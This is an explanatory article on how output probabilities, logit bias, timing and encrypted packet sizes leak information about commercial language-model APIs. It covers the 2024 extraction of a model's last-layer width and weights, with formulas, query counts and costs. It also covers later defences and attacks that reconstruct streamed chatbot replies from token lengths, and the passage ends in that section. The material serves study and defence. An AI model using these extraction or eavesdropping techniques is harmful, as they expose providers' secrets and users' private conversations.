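# How side channels and unauthorised access to language-model APIs reveal information about the model

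## What a model endpoint returns and what counts as a side channel

Large language models are programs that continue text. The companies that train the most capable ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep them on their own machines and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends a prompt to an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests for a model, and gets the model's output back. The customer never receives the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, and usually learns little about the model's size or design.

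OpenAI deliberately left GPT-4's size, hardware and training method out of its technical report, and Google likewise withheld the size and architecture of PaLM-2. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) attributes this secrecy to competition, because the models are expensive to train, and to safety, because attackers are more effective when they know more about a model.

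An endpoint's responses carry more information than their text. Researchers have inferred some of the withheld facts about models from output probabilities, response times, message sizes and usage counts. Other people have accessed endpoints without permission, for instance with stolen credentials. Gaining access is distinct from learning about the model from its responses, and most published work on model extraction (recovering a model's parameters, architecture or behaviour by querying it) relied on ordinary paid access.

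### From the client to the provider and back

Each API request includes a key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, the company accepts keys, or short-lived access tokens, as "bearer" credentials. This means the server checks the string but not who sent it. Anyone with a copy of the key can run up charges on the owner's account until the owner revokes it. Revocation takes effect within a few seconds.

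Many requests pass through a gateway, a service that forwards requests from many users to model providers, often under its own credentials. LiteLLM, for example, provides a single interface to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and one of its sample calls reaches a Claude model through Amazon's cloud, using Amazon credentials. The gateway checks the user's identity, and the provider checks the gateway's. The provider may see only the gateway's account, while the gateway handles every user's prompts and answers in readable form.

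Once the provider knows which account a key belongs to, it checks what that account may do. Some models are open only to certain customers. For example, Anthropic's *Crear un mensaje*, the Spanish edition of its reference for sending a message, lists Claude Mythos 5.1, which customers can reach only through "trusted access programs". Accounts also have limits on spending and on the rate of requests. A failed check produces an error code, and Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists the usual ones: 401 for a bad key, 403 for a key without permission, 404 for something that does not exist, 429 for an account over its limit and 529 for an overloaded service.

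Error messages can also reveal whether a model exists. Kindo's *Chat Completions API errors* lists different codes for a model that does not exist and a model that the key may not use, and T-Systems' *Error codes* makes a similar distinction. Someone who guessed the name of an unannounced model could, in principle, confirm the guess from such a reply. OpenAI avoids this by using the same wording for both cases. In *What is the error code returned by API call*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user pasted the message for an invented model name, which says that the model "does not exist or you do not have access to it".

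If all the checks pass, the model runs and the API returns a response. The sample in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* contains the generated text, a label naming the model, the reason generation stopped, and token counts for the prompt and answer. It also gives separate counts for hidden reasoning and for text served from a prompt cache (stored intermediate results that the provider reuses when a later prompt begins the same way). The response headers add a request identifier, the account's remaining limits and the number of milliseconds the server spent on the request. Anthropic returns much the same, plus the region where the model ran and its speed setting. Everything in a response besides the generated text is response metadata.

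The model label is a string that the provider or gateway writes into the response, so it may not be accurate. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what could be behind an advertised name: a smaller model, a lower-precision copy, a cheaper hidden prompt, a reduced reasoning budget, or a stored answer to a similar question. A client who sees only the text cannot detect these substitutions if the provider makes them rarely. Song is an independent researcher proposing a cryptographic remedy, and so has an interest in the problem looking serious, but the basic point holds for any ordinary API.

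### How the model produces an answer

Models read and write tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. In OpenAI's sample, the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" has seven words and counts as ten tokens. The model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a vocabulary of $l$ tokens with logits $z_1, \dots, z_l$, the probability of token $i$ is

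$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{l} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome", and assigns them logits of 3, 1 and 0 after the prompt "The capital of France is". The exponentials of the logits are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The log probabilities (natural logarithms) are −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. Each log probability is the logit minus 3.17, so log probabilities preserve the differences between logits exactly and lose only a constant that all the tokens share.

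OpenAI lets customers request the log probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though support varies by model. Customers can also set a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that the server adds to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. In the toy model, a bias of 2 on "Lyon" would make it and "Paris" equally likely, at 0.488 each. Anthropic's API reference lists no setting for log probabilities.

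The logits themselves come from something much smaller. Internally the model represents each position in the text as a vector, and the length of that vector is the hidden dimension, $h$, a measure of the model's width. The last layer multiplies the vector by a matrix $\mathbf{W}$ with $l$ rows and $h$ columns. In the notation of Carlini and colleagues, with $g_\theta(p)$ for the vector that the rest of the model computes from prompt $p$, the output is

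$$f_\theta(p) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W} \cdot g_\theta(p))$$

Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens and the hidden dimension is 2. Every list of five logits is then a weighted sum of the same two columns of $\mathbf{W}$, so the lists for all prompts lie in a single plane inside a five-dimensional space. Real models also have vocabularies much larger than their hidden dimensions. Versions of Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have hidden dimensions from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter version, $\mathbf{W}$ has about 131 million entries, roughly 2 per cent of the model's parameters.

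Response timing depends on the two stages of inference. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results called keys and values. In decode, it reuses these results to generate the output token by token. Prefill largely determines the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of output. Decode speed is usually measured by the average gap between tokens. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) equates a gap of 10 milliseconds with 100 tokens a second for one user. If the first token of a 200-token answer arrives after 0.3 seconds and the rest follow at that pace, the whole answer takes about 2.3 seconds.

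*Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) puts the two stages into formulas. Added together they give

$$T = (ax^2 + bx + c) + y\,(d + eB + fBx)$$

where $x$ is the number of input tokens, $y$ the number of output tokens and $B$ the batch size, meaning how many requests the machine is serving together. The letters $a$ to $f$ are constants for a given model and set-up. The interesting one is $d$, which mostly reflects the time needed to load the model's weights from memory for each new token. On the same hardware a model with more weights to load has a larger $d$, so the pace of the output says something about size. But $B$ is in there too, and $B$ depends on how many other customers happen to be using the machine. A stopwatch held against an endpoint measures the model, the hardware and the neighbours all at once.

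The formula also simplifies by assuming that the server handles each prefill separately, so that other people's requests do not slow it down. *From Attention to Disaggregation* (2025) warns that prefill can become a bottleneck when many prompts compete for the same processors, and long prefills can delay other users' decoding on shared hardware.

### Side channels, strictly and loosely

A side channel is information that leaks through how a system behaves, such as its timing or the size of its messages, rather than through its intended output. In early versions of Unix, for example, the login program checked passwords with a deliberately slow function that could take two or three seconds on older machines, but it ran the function only if the login name existed. A wrong password therefore took much longer to fail for a real user than for an invented one. Although the error message didn't reveal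 which names were valid, an attacker could work this out from the delay and then guess passwords only for those names. Later versions ran the function every time. Such attacks can also work across a network. In 2003, David Brumley and Dan Boneh recovered a web server's private key from its response times within hours, though over a short network distance.

By this definition, the time to first token and the sizes of encrypted packets are side channels, but log probabilities are not, because OpenAI documented them and deliberately sent them to customers who asked. Calling them a side channel is a loose use of the term, although nobody intended customers to use them to work out facts about the model's last layer. Carlini and colleagues' threat model, which states what an attacker can and cannot do, explicitly gives the attacker ordinary API access and no information from timing or other details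 of the implementation. The distinction matters in practice because a provider can remove a field from a response but cannot eliminate the time that computation takes.

The line between documented outputs and side channels is not always clear. OpenAI reports processing time in its headers, so a documented output provides a timing measurement, the textbook side channel. Token counts let customers check their bills, but they also reveal how long a model reasoned in private. Sometimes a provider adds a field purely to close a side channel. According to *Chat*, OpenAI's reference for its chat endpoint, each piece of a streamed answer includes filler by default, which evens out its size to mitigate "certain side-channel attacks". The filler is meant to hinder people watching the connection, since the customer can already read the answer and can switch the filler off.

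### Three vantage points

A paying customer sees more than any other legitimate outsider: the readable text, all the metadata, any log probabilities on offer, and the timing of each reply. The customer also chooses the prompts and can send the same one a thousand times to average out noise. But every request is tied to an identified account and counts against its limits.

Someone with a stolen key for a public endpoint receives the same fields as a legitimate customer, but somebody else is charged. Someone who controls a gateway can read prompts and responses from many users, because these pass through it in readable form. "Unauthorised access" covers both situations, so the term alone does not establish what an intruder could learn.

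An observer on the network, such as someone on the same Wi-Fi or at an internet provider, has no key, and encryption hides the prompt, the answer, the token counts and the model label. The observer can still record when packets travel, how large they are and which addresses they travel between. If the provider streams the answer, sending it in pieces as the model generates it, the record shows a series of packet sizes and the times between packets. The observer normally cannot choose the prompts, so cannot run many of the experiments that a customer can.

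### What there is to learn about a model

"Model information" can mean quite different things, and obtaining one often reveals little about the others. Some of it can be read directly from an ordinary response.

| Information | Meaning | Stated in an ordinary response? |
|---|---|---|
| Width | The hidden dimension | No |
| Depth | The number of layers the text passes through | No |
| Parameter count | The total number of learned values | No |
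| Weights | The learned values themselves | No |
| System prompt | Instructions placed ahead of the user's text | No |
| Identity and version | Which model is answering, and which release | A label, which the client cannot verify |
| Hidden reasoning | Text the model generates for itself before answering | Often a token count |
| Behaviour | How the model responds across many prompts | One example at a time |

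Width often correlates with parameter count, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so learning a model's width narrows down its parameter count. Behaviour differs from the other facts because the provider is selling it. A competitor can collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation, without learning the original's width or depth.

Some of the channels that leak information about a model also leak other users' data, which is a separate matter. Packet sizes may give an observer some idea of what a stranger is discussing with a chatbot, and a quick first token may indicate that another tenant (a customer whose requests share the same machines) recently sent the same opening text. Both are breaches of privacy, but they don't necessarily reveal anything about the model. Song separates the two when setting requirements for a proof system.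 The provider's secrets include weights, depth, width and hidden prompts, while a separate rule requires that batching not expose the requests processed together.

By default, we should assume that a stolen key for a publicly sold model reveals nothing about the model that a customer couldn't already learn. The intruder only gets free queries, logged under someone else's name. This assumption can fail if the key opens a restricted model like Claude Mythos 5.1, or if the intruder reaches a machine and not just an account. The attacker's position can matter a great deal. Carlini and colleagues' method, which worked through the API, recovered only the size of a language model's last hidden layer, but they cite earlier work by Wei and colleagues in which an attacker on the same server as the model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers.

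## How output probabilities exposed a model's last layer, 2016–2024

### Extraction before language models

In 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML sold predictions that were simpler than generated text. Their services trained a model on a customer's table of data. Users could then send in a new row and get back a class, such as "spam" or "not spam", usually with a confidence value. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that users could reconstruct the models from these confidence values.

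The easiest target was logistic regression, a model that multiplies each of $d$ input features by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + \beta)}}$$

Anyone who sees the output probability $p$ can undo the squeezing by computing $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equals $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + \beta$. Each answer therefore gives a linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all of them. For a model with one feature, two queries are enough. If an input of 0 returns 0.731, then $\beta$ is 1. If an input of 1 returns 0.953, then $w + \beta$ is 3, so $w$ is 2.

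Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to copy each of their two-class models. On Amazon's service they copied a model that recognised handwritten digits with 650 queries, which cost seven cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They used 11,125 queries to copy a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters, and the copy agreed with the original more than 99.9 per cent of the time. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, and did not try to get around the services' access controls.

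Hiding the confidence values didn't stop extraction, but attacks that used only class labels needed up to 100 times as many queries. For softmax models, rounding the confidence values to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attacks. Even when rounded to two or three places, the values were still much more useful to an attacker than labels alone.

Language models seemed safe from these earlier extraction methods. By 2023 researchers could extract somewhat deeper networks exactly, but only if the networks used ReLUs, simple units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Carlini and colleagues explain that those methods change a numerical input by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes, which doesn't work when the input is a token. Language models are also far larger, contain components the methods could not handle, and return numbers with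 limited precision. In a post about their work, they write that most people, "including us", had dismissed extraction as impractical. They had found the idea behind their attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial APIs.

They published in March 2024. That same month, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) described nearly the same method, found independently. Both attacks started at the output, whereas earlier ones had rebuilt networks from the input layer upwards.

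### Why the outputs reveal the width

Without the softmax, the last layer is simply

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{g}$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ is the hidden vector, with $h$ entries, and $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of logits. Here is a toy model with five tokens and a hidden dimension of two, run on three prompts:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, g = (2, 1) | Prompt 2, g = (1, 3) | Prompt 3, g = (0, 5) |
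|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lyon | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Rome | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Oslo | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | −5 |
| Bonn | (−1, 2) | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The logit for "Oslo" on the first prompt, for instance, is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. An outsider sees only the logits, not $\mathbf{W}$ or $\mathbf{g}$, but the third list of logits is exactly twice the second minus the first. The logits for any further prompt will also be a combination of the first two lists, because any vector with two entries is a combination of two others that don't point along the same line. Since no prompt after the second adds a new direction, the outsider can conclude that the hidden dimension is two.

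The general argument is the same. Put the logits from $n$ prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{Q}$, and the hidden vectors side by side as the columns of $\mathbf{H}$. Then $\mathbf{Q} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{H}$. The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are not combinations of the others, and a product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors. $\mathbf{W}$ has only $h$ columns, so

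$$\mathrm{rank}(\mathbf{Q}) \le h$$

The two sides are equal once there are at least $h$ prompts, unless the hidden vectors or the columns of $\mathbf{W}$ span fewer than $h$ dimensions. That is unlikely in a large model, though something similar occurred in a small one. Finlayson and colleagues call the space that the logits span the model's "image".

Real logits contain rounding errors, which can make the rank too high. Suppose the 10 in the bottom right of the table is returned as 10.01. The third column is then no longer an exact combination of the other two, and the rank rises to three. The matrix's singular values, however, barely change. They measure how strongly the data extend in each of a series of perpendicular directions, from the strongest to the weakest. For the exact table they are 14.9, 5.2 and 0, and with the error they are 14.9, 5.2 and 0.003. The first is about three times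 the second, but the second is nearly 2,000 times the third. That much larger drop shows that the table has two real directions and that the third comes from rounding.

Carlini and colleagues estimated the hidden dimension by sorting the singular values, finding the largest ratio between neighbours, and counting the values before it. They illustrated this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose hidden dimension is 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, every singular value was large, so the hidden dimension could not be determined. Beyond that number, extra prompts added no more large values. The method needs logits for only somewhat more than $h$ tokens, not the whole vocabulary, which is why measuring the hidden dimension costs much less than copying the layer.

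### Why the weights come out scrambled

The calculation that gives the singular values, singular value decomposition, splits $\mathbf{Q}$ into three factors, $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{\Sigma}\mathbf{V}^{\top}$. The first two, cut down to $h$ columns, multiply to a matrix of exactly the same shape as $\mathbf{W}$. It is in fact $\mathbf{W}$ multiplied by an unknown square matrix:

$$\mathbf{U}\mathbf{\Sigma} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{G}$$

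Better measurement does not reveal the $h \times h$ matrix $\mathbf{G}$. In the toy model, doubling the first column of $\mathbf{W}$ and halving the first entry of every hidden vector leaves every logit the same. For example, the row for "Paris" becomes (2, 0) and the first prompt's vector becomes (1, 1), but the logit is still 2. In general, $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{g} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{S})(\mathbf{S}^{-1}\mathbf{g})$ for any invertible $\mathbf{S}$, and the API returns only the product.

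Carlini and colleagues proved that the rest of the model does not rule out all of these alternatives. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, one can adjust the weights of the earlier layers so that they produce the altered hidden vectors. The resulting model has different weights from the original but gives identical outputs for every prompt.

Most models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length just before the last layer. This restricts $\mathbf{S}$ to a rotation or reflection, which leaves about $h^2/2$ unknown numbers instead of $h^2$. Carlini and colleagues have a method for recovering the last layer up to that rotation or reflection, but its running time can grow with the sixth power of $h$. They ran it on a model with 14 million parameters and judged it too slow for large production models.

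For a model 1,024 wide, $\mathbf{G}$ has about a million entries, and the error figures for stolen weights were measured after fitting all of them. To check their results, Carlini and colleagues solved for the $\mathbf{G}$ that best aligned the stolen matrix with the true $\mathbf{W}$, then measured the remaining difference. A real attacker doesn't have the true $\mathbf{W}$ and would be left with the scrambled version.

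### Rebuilding the logits from a few log probabilities

This mattered only because customers could get information about the logits, which the APIs appeared to withhold. At the start of 2024, OpenAI returned the log probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 for its newer models. But customers could also set a logit bias, which let them push any token into the top five.

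Let $R$ be the token the model already ranks first, and $i$ the token whose logit we want. Add a bias $B$ to token $i$ alone. The log probabilities that come back are

$$y_R = z_R - \log N, \qquad y_i = z_i + B - \log N$$

where $N$ is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after the bias. Nobody outside knows $N$, but it is the same in both expressions. Subtracting the second from the first removes it:

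$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

The equation in Carlini and colleagues' paper has a minus sign before $B$, but it should be a plus. In the earlier three-token example, the model gives "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome" logits of 3, 1 and 0. Adding a bias of 5 to "Rome" makes the log probability of "Paris" −2.14 and that of "Rome" −0.14. With a plus sign, the formula gives −2.14 + 0.14 + 5 = 3, which is the true gap between the original logits of "Paris" and "Rome". With a minus sign, it would give −7. Finlayson and colleagues' version of the formula also agrees with the plus sign.

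Each reply gives five log probabilities, one of which is used for the reference token, so each query yields four logits. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries for one prompt, and the rank argument requires thousands of prompts. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries by putting a very large bias on one token, so that the model wrote it over and over, and a smaller bias on four others, so that they stayed in the top five. Each repetition lengthens the text and so counts as a new prompt, and a single query returns four logits for each of these prompts.

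Finlayson and colleagues faced a different problem because OpenAI's API gave varying answers to the same query. They suspected that several copies of the model were running on slightly different hardware, and treated each answer as coming from one of a fixed number of versions, picked at random. To identify the version, they left the top two tokens unbiased and measured the gap between their log-probabilities, which doesn't depend on the biases applied to other tokens. This method takes up another of the five places and requires several times as many queries.

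They also noticed that collecting more lists takes less work once somebody has the first few. In the toy table, a person who has the first two columns needs only the "Paris" and "Lyon" entries of the third, 0 and 5, to work out the remaining three. For a real model, after the first $h$ full lists, each further list takes about $h$ logits instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. Whoever collects the first lists can publish them for others to use.

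Less generous APIs leak as well. Suppose the API returns only the top token's log probability and allows only two biases, 0 and −1. Lowering any other token by 1 makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of the change depends on how likely the lowered token was. If the top log probability goes from $y$ to $y'$, the lowered token's probability is

$$p = \frac{e^{\,y - y'} - 1}{1/e - 1}$$

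In the three-token model, a bias of −1 on "Rome" raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.844 to 0.867, and the formula correctly gives 0.042 for "Rome".

An API can even withhold log probabilities altogether. If the model always writes its most likely token, the customer raises the bias on another token until that one appears instead. For "Rome" this happens at a bias of 3, again the true gap. Each query halves the range in which the answer can lie, and biasing up to 300 tokens at once speeds things up considerably. Carlini and colleagues measured how well several of these methods recovered known logits:

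| What the API returns | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log probabilities, one used as reference | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top log probability only, bias of 0 or −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Chosen token only, one token searched at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Chosen token only, best search over many tokens | 18.0 | 3.7 |

They also tried to recover five logits from each reply by doing without a reference token. This was more efficient in theory, but it needed more queries and recovered half as many bits. The large bias gave the five tokens almost all the probability, so the formula had to subtract two nearly equal numbers, and rounding errors dominated the result.

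### Results on open models and on OpenAI's

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six models with public weights, so the results could be checked against the true values. The last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the recovered weights after alignment. For comparison, a randomly initialised matrix would have an error of about 0.02.

| Model | Actual width | Width found | Error in weights |
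|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 0.00005 |

GPT-2 Small is the exception, because the method finds only 757 directions where the model has room for 768. Carlini and colleagues collected the model's hidden vectors over 10,000 queries and confirmed that they occupied only 757 directions. When they repeated this with more precise arithmetic, the 11 missing directions appeared but were very weak. The method counts only the directions a model noticeably uses, so if the logits are free of noise, its result is safest read as a lower limit on the number the designers chose.

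The results that fall one short have a different explanation. Many models use a step called LayerNorm just before the last layer. It subtracts the average of the hidden vector's entries, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a fixed offset, which restores it. The main alternative, RMSNorm, doesn't subtract the average. If an outsider subtracts the mean logit vector over all prompts, the offset cancels and the count drops by one for LayerNorm but not for RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues found this drop in ada and babbage, two older OpenAI models, so the same data that gave the models' width also revealed that they used LayerNorm.

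OpenAI gave them permission in advance to attack five of its models, and confirmed the results afterwards:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of width | Cost of whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

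Carlini and colleagues got all five widths exactly right. They published the first three because OpenAI had retired those models, and withheld the other two at the company's request. They extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, with errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007, and deleted the data. The evidence is strong because OpenAI, which owned the models, checked the numbers. The attack required only an ordinary account. Extracting ada's layer cost $4, and a stolen key would have avoided that charge without revealing anything more.

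In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 lists of token probabilities from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo, 0125, and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the model's width was 4,096, arguing that faulty outputs can only inflate the count and that designers usually pick powers of two, but they had no confirmation of this figure. On their open test models, which were between 512 and 1,024 wide, the drop had matched the width exactly.

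The first half of that argument is sound. The second is weaker, because not all model widths are powers of two. The width of babbage-002 is 1,536, and versions of LLaMA have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. Explaining a measurement of 4,600 with a true width of 4,096 also requires assuming that about 500 of the 6,000 lists were corrupt. The measured range includes another round number, 4,608, which is a multiple of 512, as 1,536 is. The measurement supports a width of at most about 4,650, and the figure of 4,096 is a guess.

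They also suggested that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, since most known models of that width do. This inference is less well supported. They note that the total parameter count could be much higher if the model is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the weights for each token.

### The defences and their costs

The attack depends on two API settings, so the obvious defence is to remove one. Without logit bias, customers can't choose which tokens they see, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to rebuild the full output from such an API. But customers also use logit bias to keep a model's answers within a fixed format, or to steer a model in ways that imitate retraining it. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a block-list, which would keep some of this usefulness by letting customers forbid tokens, though not promote them. The list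 would have to be short, because customers who could block any number of tokens and still see log probabilities for the rest could block the top few, read the next few, and repeat this through the whole vocabulary.

A milder defence is to allow logit bias and log probabilities, but not in the same request. Carlini and colleagues estimate that combining them makes the attack ten times cheaper. At that ratio, measuring the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would have cost about $2,000 instead of $200, which would deter a student but is unlikely to deter a rival company.

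A provider can also add small random errors, or noise, to the logits, which makes real directions harder to tell from rounding error. The noise should be the same each time a customer repeats a prompt; otherwise the customer can average it away. A little noise doesn't stop the method, and adding more makes the probabilities less useful to everyone. Providers often store weights at reduced precision to save memory, which is itself a kind of noise. When Carlini and colleagues cut LLaMA 7B from 16 bits per weight to 8 and then to 4, the method found the same width with the same number of queries.

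A provider can also make a model look wider than it is by adding columns to $\mathbf{W}$, perpendicular to the real ones, and giving them random inputs on every request. The added columns have to be large enough to look genuine and small enough not to change the model's text. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small, making its width appear to be 1,024. The method needs no retraining, but it makes the last layer slightly bigger and adds a little randomness to the output. It disguises only the width, since the real columns are still in the matrix.

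The more thorough remedies require substantial resources. The rank argument fails if the model has a second, wider layer after a nonlinear step, but that layer would need one row for every token in the vocabulary and even more columns than rows. With 100,000 tokens, it would add over ten billion weights, more than all of LLaMA 7B. Finlayson and colleagues note that other designs avoid the bottleneck more efficiently, but the provider would have to train a new model.

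To limit biased queries per prompt, a provider has to keep track of every prompt. It also has to pool the records of all customers in case one attacker opens many accounts, and keeping those pooled records creates a privacy risk. Researchers have often found ways past software that looks for suspicious patterns of queries.

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected providers in December 2023 and waited the customary 90 days before publishing. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both made a mild fix, restricting the use of logit bias together with log probabilities. Anthropic did not need to change its API because it had never offered logit bias.

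At OpenAI, the bias still affects which token the model writes, but no longer changes the log probabilities that the API returns. Customers noticed the change at once. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user had been putting a bias of 100 on a few chosen tokens so that the log probabilities would cover only those. This was useful when the model had to pick from a list of options, but it no longer worked. Another user, in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dated the change to 4 March and found that the API now returned 20 log probabilities instead of five. The increase doesn't undo the protection, because the 20 are the ones that the model ranks highest and the customer can't swap them for others. According to a later reply in *Logit_bias not working as expected*, OpenAI made the change because the old behaviour had let researchers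 work out model parameters.

The change did not stop the leak completely. The bias still affects which token the model outputs, so the search methods that use no log probabilities still work, though they need more queries. Finlayson and colleagues add that anyone who can start from lists collected earlier needs fewer queries, as long as the last layer has not changed.

By 2026, most commercial providers had stopped offering logit bias and returned the log probability of only the token the model wrote, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's reference, however, still documents both logit bias and top log probabilities. These limits disable the 2024 methods but not the paper's own method, NightVision, which estimates the width less exactly.

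### What one layer is worth

A competitor who extracted ada's last layer for $4 could not have done much with it, because the layer only turns hidden vectors into logits and the competitor would still lack the layers that produce those vectors. The method works because the last step is a plain matrix multiplication. Carlini and colleagues explain in their post that a single nonlinear step is enough to break the method. There is one before the last layer, so an attacker cannot simply repeat the procedure on the next layer down.

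The scrambling may be hard to undo. Providers often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, which allows only a limited set of values, so in principle only one choice of $\mathbf{G}$ would turn the stolen matrix into weights that all have allowed values. There is no known fast general method for solving this class of problem. Particular cases can still be easy, and Carlini and colleagues leave open whether this is one of them.

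The width is more informative than the weights, because a rival could use it to guess a model's size and, from that, its running cost. But knowing that a model is 2,048 wide does not help anyone build a better one, as Finlayson and colleagues point out. Carlini and colleagues, who had more reason to stress the danger, also saw no immediate practical consequences. Competitors who want a model's abilities can copy them more directly through distillation. Full lists of probabilities help with this because they carry more information than the text alone, and they also help to reconstruct hidden prompts. Distillation and prompt reconstruction were both threats before 2024, and the new methods only made the lists cheaper to get.

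The strongest practical use of this work is checking on providers. Two models almost never share the same image (the set of outputs a model can produce), so the image can serve as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues compared an output from one training checkpoint of a small Pythia model with the images of other checkpoints and of similar models. The output fitted only the image of the checkpoint that had produced it. An auditor could use this to catch a company selling somebody else's open model under its own name, even behind a hidden prompt. The company could avoid detection by retraining the model slightly.

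Comparing a model's outputs over time can also show what the provider changed. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the model's image stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the image also changes, the last layer is different. Finlayson and colleagues thought these uses were valuable enough that providers should consider leaving their APIs as they were. OpenAI's API change that March also made this kind of audit more expensive.

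## What observers of encrypted traffic and request logs can infer, 2024–2026

The extraction methods of 2024 required an account because they used log probabilities returned in the response. An observer on the network needs no account or key, but sees only the sizes and timing of encrypted messages. Most of researchers' inferences from such records concern users' conversations, but a few concern how the provider speeds up its model, how it groups tokens into messages and, in one case, the text it stores to help the model run faster.

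### Why encryption leaves size and timing visible

Traffic to model endpoints normally uses TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption behind "https" addresses. The client and server agree on a secret key, and the sender uses it to scramble each message. Most modern ciphers combine every byte of the message with one byte of key-derived noise, so the scrambled version is as long as the original plus a fixed overhead $C$. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write this as

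$$\mathrm{size(ciphertext)} = \mathrm{size(plaintext)} + C$$

TLS is designed to hide what a message contains, but not how long it is or when it was sent, so leaks of length and timing are not a flaw in the protocol. Some ciphers work on blocks of 16 bytes, which rounds message sizes up and hides small differences in length.

Most chat services stream an answer token by token, so an answer of 200 tokens can show an observer the sizes of 200 messages and the 199 time gaps between them. If a provider sends the whole answer at once, the observer learns only one size and one delay.

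### Reconstructing replies from token lengths

The first attack on streamed answers, published in March 2024, used only the sizes. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, noticed that many services sent either the newest token alone or the whole answer so far. In the second case, subtracting the size of each message $m_{i-1}$ from that of the next gives the length $t_i$ of the token just added:

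$$t_i = |m_i| - |m_{i-1}|$$

Suppose the answer is "I need more details about your rash." and each message carries 100 bytes of overhead. The messages are 101, 106, 111, 119, 125, 130, 135 and 136 bytes long. The differences are 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, which are the lengths of the words after "I", each with its leading space, and of the full stop. A length of 1 nearly always means punctuation, so an observer can also guess where sentences end.

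Many sentences fit the same sequence of lengths. Weiss and colleagues give the example of "She has a ____ and a ____", with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun missing. English has at least 880 of the first and 905 of the second, which makes nearly 800,000 possible sentences. To choose among the possibilities, the researchers trained two language models to translate sequences of lengths into English. One reconstructed the opening of an answer, and the other reconstructed each later segment, using the previous guess as context. They trained the models on GPT-4's own answers because chatbots reuse stock phrases, especially at the start. When they trained on ordinary text instead, the success rate fell to 5 per cent.

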